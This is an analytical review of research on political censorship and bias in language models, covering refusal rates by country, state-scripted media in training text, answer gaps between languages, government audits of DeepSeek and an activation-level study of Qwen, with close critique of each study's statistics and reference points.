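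Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. The models refused about 24% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 11% for the other four permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% for Taiwan and 7.5% for the other four. Taiwan has robust protections for free speech, so its own laws can't explain this. The models may have learned that Taiwan is a delicate subject because China claims it. (The Board's table of these figures seems to have some model names on the wrong rows. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25% for Taiwan, though the text says that this model refused nothing. The averages are the same whichever rows the names belong on.)

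### How much can ten places prove?

The Board had thousands of responses but only ten places, and the claim is about places. An exact permutation test shows how much ten places can tell us. If the labels "restrictive" and "permissive" had nothing to do with refusals, any five of the ten places would be equally likely to carry the restrictive label. The number of ways to choose five from ten is

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

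The most extreme possible result is that the five restrictive places have the five highest refusal rates. This would happen by chance one time in 252, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.004.

CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes* lists China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as the places with the highest refusal rates, followed by Taiwan, which ranked ahead of Turkey. Only one of the 252 possible groupings separates the places better, the one that puts Taiwan in Turkey's place, so the one-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. Counting equally large gaps in the opposite direction doubles it to 0.016.

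The Board's own test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0002 (z = 3.69), some 70 times smaller than the permutation test's. It used a mixed model, which estimates the effect of the restrictive label while allowing for differences between models, places and targets. The smaller p-value depends on assumptions, mainly that the remaining differences between places follow a bell curve, and ten places are too few to check that. Both tests still suggest that the gap is more than luck.

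The mixed model also estimates that the odds of refusal are 8.6 times as high for restrictive places (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27). The overall percentages give an odds ratio of only (0.34/0.66)/(0.14/0.86) = 3.2. The estimates differ because the mixed model compares places within the same language model, while the overall percentages include language models that never refuse. The Board's headline, "more than twice as likely", describes the average and is easier to defend.

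Adding places would lower the limit of 1 in 252, but asking each question 500 times instead of five would not. With twenty places, ten of each kind, the limit would be 1 in 184,756, because that is the number of possible groupings. Adding Partly Free countries, which the study did not include, could also show whether refusals rise gradually as speech becomes less free or jump once a country has a reputation for jailing critics.

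The choice of places may also have increased the gap. The Board picked restrictive places that were "well represented in content moderation discourse". Models' training data probably includes more about speech laws in those places than in an obscure dictatorship, so models may be more likely to associate those places with legal trouble.

### Fame, monarchy or danger?

A p-value can't tell us why the two groups differ. The flyer requests about named leaders help to rule out some explanations. This table shows how many of five requests each model refused, leaving out Cambodia's King Norodom Sihamoni, whose flyer Gemini 3 Pro and Llama refused all five times:

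| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
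| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Laws against insulting a monarch fit the pattern better than monarchy in general. Thailand enforces such a law, and Gemini 3 Pro mentioned these laws in its reasoning for almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. Monarchy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because all three models wrote every flyer against King Charles but refused most of those against Xi, who is not a king. Fame alone doesn't explain it either, because the models treated Xi and Trump very differently even though both are famous.

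The models' stated reasons are poor evidence of why they refuse, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Erdogan, explaining that "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all ten flyers against Trump and King Charles.

Danger to the user is harder to rule out. The flyer request began "There is a protest in" and then named the place, so a request for a flyer against the Thai king implied that somebody would hand it out in Thailand. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but its prompts didn't test that case, because they placed the protest in the restrictive country and didn't indicate that the user was in Australia.

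Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which suggests that concern about street protests explains some of the refusals. Repeating the test with a protest in Brisbane would show how much. If the gap disappeared, the models were probably reacting to the danger, and if it remained, they would be protecting foreign governments from lawful criticism in Australia.

The Board could fairly reply that the law creates the danger, so a model that refuses for safety still spreads the law's effect. But the cause matters for the remedy, because a user in Bangkok may need a warning about the risk, while a user in Brisbane just needs the flyer. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped to lead the research, writes that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

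### What the models said when they gave an opinion

When the models did answer the opinion questions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick showed both of these seemingly conflicting patterns. It never recommended supporting a restrictive government, but it often advised against protesting. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their rationale, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive places. The Board scored "don't protest" as favourable to the government, but many of these answers look like safety advice.

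The statistical evidence is weaker here than for refusals. The p-values were 0.03 for support and 0.02 for protest, and the question about job performance showed no difference. Testing three questions raises the chance of a false positive, and the strict Bonferroni correction for this would require a p-value below 0.017, which neither result meets. A few models also supplied most of the answers, because the others usually declined.

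The results for individual models show why a level claim needs care. Grok 4 Fast gave favourable answers about China only 2% of the time, but it also scored 2% for Chile and 3% for the United States. It seems to answer almost any such question against the government, so its low score for China is weak evidence of hostility to China in particular. DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers 84% of the time for China and 2% for Turkey, and all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about China were favourable. The difference between DeepSeek-R1's scores for China and Turkey is much better evidence of a lean than either score alone.

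### Should a model treat all governments alike?

The comparison of 34% with 14% counts any gap between the two groups as a problem, so its reference point is equal treatment. This makes sense for requests for help, because a person who wants a limerick about Xi deserves the same service as one who wants a limerick about Trump.

Equal treatment works much less well for opinions. To pass, a model would have to recommend supporting the Saudi and British governments equally often. But the governments differ in whether they hold free elections and whether they jail their critics, which a reasonable person could count as a reason to support one and not the other. Paired political essays raise the same problem when the evidence favours one side.

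A model can also treat two groups equally by serving both badly. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 23% of requests for critical material in one group and 24% in the other.

Another of the Board's reference points, international human rights law, avoids this problem. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The United Nations Human Rights Committee interprets the article as strongly protecting political expression, and considers laws that punish criticism of the authorities incompatible with it. The Covenant is a treaty between states, but under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should also respect human rights, and should look for ways to honour them even when national law conflicts with them.

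This standard supports a level claim about each refusal, whichever country it concerns. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 55% of requests for critical material about the permissive places. Equal treatment uses that figure only as a baseline for the restrictive places, but human rights law requires a justification for each of those refusals. The standard also distinguishes criticism from incitement. The Board accepts that companies should remove content that incites violence, so the 92% refusal rate for violent requests isn't in itself a failure.

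However, human rights law doesn't specify how many refusals an auditor should accept from a model. It is also debatable whether a model restricts anybody's speech by declining to write a limerick, since the user can write one without help. The Board points out that many products may use the same model, and that their users can't see why a request failed. This is a good argument for its main recommendations, that companies should publish governments' demands and tell users when a law or policy has affected an answer.

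### State-scripted news in the training text

The Board could only observe what models wrote, but Waight and colleagues tried to find a cause in six studies, starting with the models' training data.

The researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for overlapping passages in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread elsewhere on the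 web.

How large 1.64% seems depends on the comparison. Waight and colleagues describe it as about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For that figure, they identified state media by matching text but Wikipedia by web address, which misses Wikipedia text copied to other sites. When they matched text for both, the ratio was 12. State-coordinated text is still far more common, but the choice of method more than tripled the apparent difference.

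AI companies don't publish their training text, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. The researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases and checked whether the models produced a near copy of the rest. The models did this for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. Their training text therefore probably included the state's wording, but this doesn't show that the wording changed any answers about politics.

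### The extra-training experiment

In the third study, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra training on Chinese text and found that it became more favourable to the Chinese government. They compared scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects from the same years, and general web pages. The reference point was Llama 2 without the extra Chinese text, and 50% means no difference from it, according to the companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*.

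All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect came from Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the largest effect. After training each version on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country, while the one trained on general web pages still called it autocratic.

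This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training text, so it provides the strongest causal evidence. But an anonymous referee, whose report Nature published with the article, objected that the experiment doesn't resemble commercial training. Companies mix state propaganda with neutral and critical text, while this experiment fed a small model almost nothing but propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that a large share of the text about Chinese leaders and institutions in their open collection is state-coordinated. They also agreed that the experiment is only suggestive, and noted that text used late in training probably influences a model more. The referee seems right that we can't use the result to estimate the effect on ChatGPT or Claude. We can be more confident about the direction of the effect, since the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

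### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to China's government, leaders or institutions. The researchers had translated each pair of answers into one language, so the assistants didn't know which answer had come from which prompt. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

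That control shows that Chinese prompts don't simply produce more favourable answers about everything. With language models as judges, the answer to the Chinese prompt on questions about China was more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the answers were, so many small differences could produce the same score as many large ones.

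The fifth study used real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The researchers took 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share, and found the same pattern. A referee doubted that these users were typical, so the researchers added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites and got the same result. However, they estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics, and about half of those in their sample asked for essays or other writing instead of information or an opinion.

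These two studies show that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media caused the change. Chinese text may also be more favourable because its writers are afraid to criticise the government, which would still be an effect of state control, or because they are patriotic, which may not be.

### Thirty-seven countries and the World Press Freedom Index

If state control of the media shapes the answers, other countries with unfree media should show the same pattern. For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Sweden, that each contain at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. A language model judged which answer was more favourable to the country.

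The researchers compared the results with each country's average score in the World Press Freedom Index for 2022 and 2023, leaving out earlier years because RSF had changed its method. In countries with lower scores, the answer in the national language was more often the favourable one. In the freest countries, the two Claude models' answers differed little between the languages, and the GPT models' answers were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

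The index is an imperfect measure of state media control, since it also covers journalists' safety and the economics of the press. At a referee's suggestion, the researchers tried five of V-Dem's more specific measures, including how often a government blocks political websites. The pattern held, though it was weaker for governments' technical capacity to censor, because a country like Haiti can have little such capacity and still not have a very free press.

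### Is English a fair baseline?

When a model's own English answers are the reference point, a gap can come from either language. In this invented example, the scores run from 0 (hostile) to 100 (favourable):

| | Answers in the national language | Answers in English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with an unfree press | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Country with a free press | 60 | 65 | −5 |

The gap follows press freedom only because English text is harsher about the unfree country. The answers in the two national languages are equally favourable.

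Waight and colleagues saw this problem and repeated 30% of the prompts in Spanish and Chinese instead of English. Chinese is the harder test because Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments, which should shrink the gap. The pattern held in every case except Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese, so the English-language press is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But Spanish and Chinese are also foreign languages in these countries, and foreigners may generally think less of governments that suppress their press. Scoring the answers in each language separately, as in the table, would test this more directly.

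The judges could be another source of error. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models, but the results barely changed when GPT-4o judged Claude's answers too. For the study of Chinese and English prompts, the researchers corrected the judges' errors with a sample of human ratings and got similar results. That check covered only Chinese and English, and the judges may be less reliable in a language like Turkmen. For the Claude models, the gap was somewhat smaller when the judge read the answers in the national language instead of in English.

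Questions about leaders showed much smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions. Waight and colleagues suggest this is because Claude avoids judging politicians. The choice of leaders may also have contributed. In most countries, half the leaders came from the opposition, and it isn't clear which answer about a dissident reflects better on the country.

Both the researchers and Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* stress that the 37-country result is a correlation. Countries with unfree media differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and how much text they put online. Waight and colleagues argue that state media control best explains the results of all six studies together. This seems reasonable for China, where they also found state media text in training data and ran an experiment, but for the other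 countries they have only the correlation and the analogy with China.

A smaller test in the supplement suggests that the mechanism doesn't require censorship. The researchers asked models in 56 languages when children should receive various vaccines. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, they estimated that GPT-4o gave the right national answer about 8% of the time if the country had 60% of its language's speakers, and almost 17% of the time if it had 98%. Health ministries apparently also influence what models say in their countries' languages. A gap between languages is therefore a reason to suspect state control, but doesn't prove it.

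### Do newer models still do this?

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated several of the tests on newer models. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language across 38 countries. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed the state's phrases much more often than the older ones.

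The correlation is very strong, but it isn't directly comparable with the original results. *Cross-National Audit*, the page that describes the new method, adds China to the 37 countries, and the researchers had based their theory on China. They also removed every question that a model refused in either language, though they had kept refusals in the original study. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. If it refused the most sensitive ones, the comparison leaves out the clearest evidence of restriction.

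DeepSeek also shows the limits of using English as the baseline. A model that is equally favourable to the Chinese government in both languages scores 50%, the same as one that is equally critical in both. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine newer models, in English as well as in Chinese. In the original article, DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions. To find this, the researchers had to compare models from different countries rather than compare each model's answers in two languages.

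## How have studies compared models from different countries, and against what?

Like Waight and colleagues, several other teams have asked models from different countries the same questions. Their results depend on who chose the questions and which models they tested.

### 145 questions about China

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Seven of the nine date from 2023, including ChatGLM, an early Chinese model. Only DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o are from 2025. The researchers wrote the questions in June 2023, and nearly all are requests to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation.

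According to their supplement, Pan and Xu took 74 topics from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked, 57 from Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and 14 from events censored on Chinese social media. They planned 100 conversations per model, each with the questions in a new random order, but got fewer from Baidu's Ernie Bot at some settings.

They counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This rule agreed with other ways of judging refusals over 90% of the time, but it counts honest admissions of ignorance as refusals and misses long refusals. A reply was "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key facts. For example, a reply about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested.

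These results are for questions in Chinese, averaged over the settings at which each model ran. Lengths are in characters and exclude refusals.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Length, all questions | Length, 30 less-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 8% | 337 | 422 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 22% | 406 | 591 |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | 18% | 247 | 322 |
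| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 9% | 447 | 457 |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (US) | 2.8% | not scored | 328 | 331 |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2% | 10% | 386 | 415 |
| Llama 2 (US) | 1.3% | not scored | 318 | 322 |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 0% | 7% | 516 | 546 |
| GPT-4o (US) | 0% | 8% | 982 | 1,114 |

The gap in refusals is obvious. The accuracy results are less clear, because BaiChuan and ChatGLM appear slightly more accurate than GPT-4. But BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions and was inaccurate on only 8%, so refusals can't have been counted as inaccurate replies. If refusals were still included in the total, as the number of observations in the supplement suggests, BaiChuan got about 21% of the questions it answered completely wrong, compared with about 35% for DeepSeek, 11% for GPT-4 and 10% for ChatGLM. A model can therefore lower its inaccuracy rate by refusing questions it would get wrong. The scoring agreed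 with human judgements only 83% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

Some inaccurate replies look deliberate. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. Another reply described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That could just as well be a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up when it lacks the facts. Pan and Xu acknowledge that hallucinations account for some of the inaccuracy.

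Pan and Xu also report that the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even when refusals are excluded. The Chinese models averaged 359 characters and the American models 506, but most of that gap comes from GPT-4o. Without it, the American average falls to 387.

### What the two controls rule out

Chinese models might refuse more for reasons unrelated to censorship, such as weaker technology or different customers. To test this, Pan and Xu picked out 30 less sensitive questions from the 145, on subjects the Chinese government discusses publicly, such as Xi Jinping, the Great Famine and the law against domestic violence. If the Chinese models were just worse at answering questions, they should have done about as badly on these as on the rest.

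They refused far less often. Their answers were also longer than on the full list, by 46% for DeepSeek, 30% for Ernie Bot and 25% for BaiChuan. No American model's answers were more than 13% longer. These percentages are better evidence than the raw lengths, because comparing each model with itself accounts for how wordy it usually is.

The comparison probably understates the contrast in refusals, because the full list includes the 30 less sensitive questions. If BaiChuan refused none of the 30, its refusal rate on the other 115 would be 60.2% × 145/115 ≈ 76%.

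Pan and Xu chose the 30 using their own judgement, then checked that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. Subjects that are easy to find on Baidu probably also appear often in Chinese training text, while imprisoned dissidents do not. A model could therefore do worse on the sensitive questions because its training text contained less about them, even if its developer did not train it to refuse.

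English websites have plenty of material on the dissidents, so a model that lacked only Chinese text about them should do much better when prompted in English. Pan and Xu prompted every model except Ernie Bot in English as well as Chinese. The models generally refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Missing Chinese text therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between Chinese and American models, though a Chinese developer may also have used less English text about these subjects.

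The two versions of a question also don't always match. The Chinese version uses "the June Fourth incident" where the English uses "the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre", and "internet commentators" where the English uses their mocking nickname, the "50 Cent Party". The blunter wording may have raised the English refusal rate, which would make the language gap look smaller than it is.

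Another hint comes from ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models. Pan and Xu tested a version from before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. But this is only one model, and they note that its academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate. They conclude that training text, markets and technology may partly explain their results but can't fully explain them.

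The averages are also less informative because they combine models from two years. The only Chinese model and the only American model from 2025 had refusal rates of 36% and 0%, so the gap had not closed by then. Even so, these results are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

### What a list from one country can show

Pan and Xu's results support the narrow claim that these Chinese models give users less information than these American ones about subjects the Chinese state restricts. This answers their question of whether China's internet censorship carries over into its language models. The results don't show that Chinese models are more restricted on all subjects, or that American models are unrestricted. Pan and Xu didn't ask the American models any questions chosen because an American company or official might prefer to avoid them.

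The choice of topic list can change which model appears more restricted. Suppose countries A and B each have a list of sensitive topics. A's model refuses 40% of A's list and 5% of B's, while B's model refuses 2% of A's list and 30% of B's. An auditor who uses only A's list will find that A's model refuses 20 times as often as B's, while one who uses only B's list will find that B's model refuses six times as often as A's. Both results are correct, but neither shows which model is more restricted overall.

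Google's Gemini declined nearly all of Barmettler's questions about Swiss referendums, a restriction that a list of questions about China would miss.

### Political figures from around the world

To avoid relying on a list from one country, Noels and colleagues asked models about politicians, activists, diplomats and soldiers from around the world. Everyone on their list has a Wikipedia article in all six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Their panel has 14 entries, of which seven are American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli. Two of the American entries are Gemini, one of them with Google's default safety filters on.

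They collected 156,486 responses and classified 3.3% as refusals. They classified another 8.8% as hallucinations and excluded them, reasoning that no company would deliberately train its model to invent facts. Pan and Xu would have counted many of these answers, for example a made-up biography of a dissident, as completely inaccurate and a possible sign of censorship.

Noels and colleagues conclude that models mostly tailor censorship to the provider's home audience. The refusals by birthplace partly support this:

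- The two Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia.
- DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more about people born in China than about others.
- Gemini with its filters on refused most about people from the United States and other developed countries.

This is an advantage of a worldwide list, since Pan and Xu's questions could not have revealed the pattern for Gemini.

But many models showed no such pattern, including Baidu's, which the study calls Wenxiaoyan. The results by language fit the conclusion about home audiences even less well. The Russian models refused most in Russian, but DeepSeek and Qwen refused most in Arabic, and Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese. The conclusion seems right for the Russian models and only partly right for the others.

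A worldwide list also has few questions about any one country. Only 57 of the 2,371 people were born in China. Many of the dissidents in Pan and Xu's list may not be famous enough to have articles in six languages, so the worldwide list probably misses some of the people a censor would most want to hide.

Small numbers are an even bigger problem for soft censorship, because a missing point counts only if 80% of the models mention it. For accusations of crimes, the models reached that level of agreement on 102 of 408 people from other Asian countries but only nine of the 57 born in China. With nine people, one omission moves a model's score by 11 percentage points.

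The threshold can also hide an omission that the Chinese models share. Suppose all 14 models describe a Chinese official, and the three Chinese models leave out the same accusation. At most 11 of the 14 (79%) then mention it, which is just below the threshold, so the method records no omission for any model.

### When the average model is the zero

Noels and colleagues took their responses from a larger collection, so their study is not independent of the one that produced it. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) built that collection for *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* by asking 19 models about 3,991 people to find out how favourably each model described each person.

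Each model first described the person. In a new conversation, the same model read its description and rated the writer's opinion of the person from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers turned these ratings into numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them for 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it.

Buyl and colleagues set the zero for each tag at the average of the groups they compare, and decline to say which model is neutral. They also subtract each group's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The first step alone makes a group's score depend on which other groups are included. Suppose the average ratings of human rights advocates are 0.80 for Western models, 0.75 for Russian, 0.70 for Chinese and 0.55 for models from Arab countries. The average is 0.70, so the Chinese models score zero. Without the Arab models, the average rises to 0.75 and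 the Chinese models score −0.05, which makes them look critical of human rights advocates although their answers are the same.

The largest difference, greater than that between Chinese and Western models, was between the models from Arab countries and all the others, but the Arab group consisted of only two fairly small models. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. When Chinese models answering in Chinese were compared with American models answering in English, the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were, with some exceptions, more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

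That last comparison changes both the language and the model's origin, so it can't show how much either one contributes. The study is also weaker because every model rated its own descriptions. If a Chinese model and an American model wrote the same sentence about a dissident, one might rate it as negative and the other as neutral. The researchers' adjustment removes a general tendency to rate people highly, but not a tendency that applies only to dissidents.

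The title also slightly overstates the evidence. Buyl and colleagues found that models from different regions describe people differently, which fits with models reflecting their creators' ideology. But they measured only the models' views, and the training text could produce similar differences even if it doesn't reflect what the developers believe.

### The American government's test of DeepSeek

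In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

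The test used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones. The American models did so in 2% to 3%. V3.1's rate was roughly twice the American rate in English and four to six times the American rate in Chinese, but even in Chinese, 88% of its responses did not agree with the talking points.

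CAISI's reference models were all American, so this result doesn't show whether DeepSeek repeats the party's narratives more than a French or Russian model would. CAISI also counted only the Chinese government's narratives, so an American model could repeat every misleading claim by an American administration without affecting its score. If a Chinese agency used the same method with a list of American narratives, American models might well do worse than Chinese ones.

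The report also had a political purpose. The Trump administration directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models in its AI Action Plan. NIST called them "adversary AI" in its announcement, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". This political purpose is a reason to want the question set and the list of narratives to come from someone without a stake in the result. The numbers could still be right, and they point in the same direction as Pan and Xu's.

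The word "inaccurate" helps CAISI's case because it bases the judgment on evidence and not only on American opinion. Repeating a false narrative is an error whichever government started it. But a statement that China's policies in Tibet have brought development, for example, could be accurate about roads and still be misleading about the policies' other effects.

### Later tests with other standards

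CAISI tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions and narratives, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-5 was the only American model in the published comparison.

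NIST calls a higher score "more censored", but a model that agrees with a talking point is producing state-favoured content, which is different from withholding information. A model that refused every question would agree with nothing and would presumably score as uncensored, so training a model to refuse instead of repeating the official line would look like an improvement.

CAISI's next DeepSeek report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), covers only the model's abilities and cost, so it doesn't show whether the newer model repeats fewer narratives.

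Sarah Cook, an independent researcher, describes a test in which Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda. Its answer about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha referred vaguely to international concern and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". A set of test questions limited to subjects censored inside China would have missed these problems.

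In *Guided Intelligence*, a broader, qualitative study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested Chinese models and models that other companies had built on them. They found that none of the ten companies' models was "completely free" of Chinese information guidance, the party's term for steering public opinion. This is a claim about the level of guidance in these models, judged by a very strict standard. Official Chinese wording is common on the web, so models with no Chinese ancestry might also fail, and we would need to know how many do to interpret the result.

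A more useful comparison in Cook's account is between Qwen's treatment of China and its treatment of other countries. Qwen's reasoning about China contained an instruction to be "positive and constructive" and avoid criticism, while the instruction for the United States, Kenya and Belgium was to be "neutral and objective". Because the reference point is Qwen's own treatment of other countries, we don't need to assume that an American model is neutral.

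Companies that test or sell AI have published comparisons too. Vals AI, an American testing company, asked models from China, the United States and elsewhere hundreds of questions about China. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, says the common view that Chinese models never criticise their government is too simple. For example, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, then described the evidence.

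Vals AI is unusually open about its reference point. It counts an answer as leaning towards China if the answer agrees with official positions, describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or supports government authority. Readers who reject that perspective can at least see where they disagree. But the first criterion could count a true statement as leaning towards China just because the Chinese government also makes it.

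Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that competes with the Chinese companies it tested, judged models by whether their answers were balanced. On 967 sensitive topics, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the other cases, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. These responses affect users differently, so the separate counts matter more than the total.

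### DeepSeek in the middle of American politics

DeepSeek looks very different when the reference point is the American press. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) gave four models centrist outlets' reports on 1,018 American political events and asked for neutral summaries. They measured whether each summary was closer to a left-wing or a right-wing outlet's report on the same event.

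They did this by converting every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts are more alike. A summary's lean is

similarity to the right-wing report − similarity to the left-wing report

so zero means that the summary is equally similar to both. The researchers, who work in Singapore, describe DeepSeek as the most politically neutral of the four. They found that Google's Gemini leaned right and that GPT-4o-mini leaned slightly left.

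However, the statistical tests found no significant difference between DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. Only Gemini differed significantly, and by at most 0.005 in similarity. It would be safer to call DeepSeek as balanced as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen than to call it "most balanced". All four models also summarised the same centrist articles, which left them little room to add their own political lean.

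DeepSeek didn't rank first in the researchers' other tests. The models classified news articles as left, centre or right, and the researchers scored the direction of their mistakes from −1 (all towards the left) to +1 (all towards the right). DeepSeek scored +0.20 on election news and −0.49 on news about race. Gemini was closer to zero on elections, at +0.15, and GPT-4o-mini was closer on race, at −0.09.

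In a third test, the models voted on United Nations resolutions from 1946 to 2012. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen agreed with China's actual votes less often than chance would predict, but the American model Gemini did not. The prompt didn't specify which country the models represented, so the result is weak evidence about Chinese policy. But it shows that a model's origin doesn't predict its position on every political test.

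All of this is compatible with CAISI's finding. A model can summarise a dispute between Republicans and Democrats fairly and still repeat the Chinese government's account of Tibet. Neither DeepSeek's developers nor Chinese regulators have an obvious reason to make the model take sides on American taxes. Descriptions of DeepSeek as balanced and as slanted can both be true if each one specifies the subject and the comparison.

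### Looking inside Qwen

The choice of comparison matters even when researchers study a model's internal workings. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, looked for patterns in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that other models lack. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Wu and Che first built a dictionary of recurring patterns in the activations of four Western models (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo).

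They then used this dictionary to reconstruct Qwen's activations as closely as possible and studied what was left:

remainder = Qwen's activations − reconstruction from the four models' patterns

The remainder contained patterns connected with emergency powers, closing media outlets during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. To test whether these patterns affected Qwen's answers, Wu and Che weakened them while the model was writing. On one set of political prompts, refusals fell from 100% to 64%. On another, the share of answers that stressed law and order fell from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts, on subjects such as recipes and mathematics, hardly changed.

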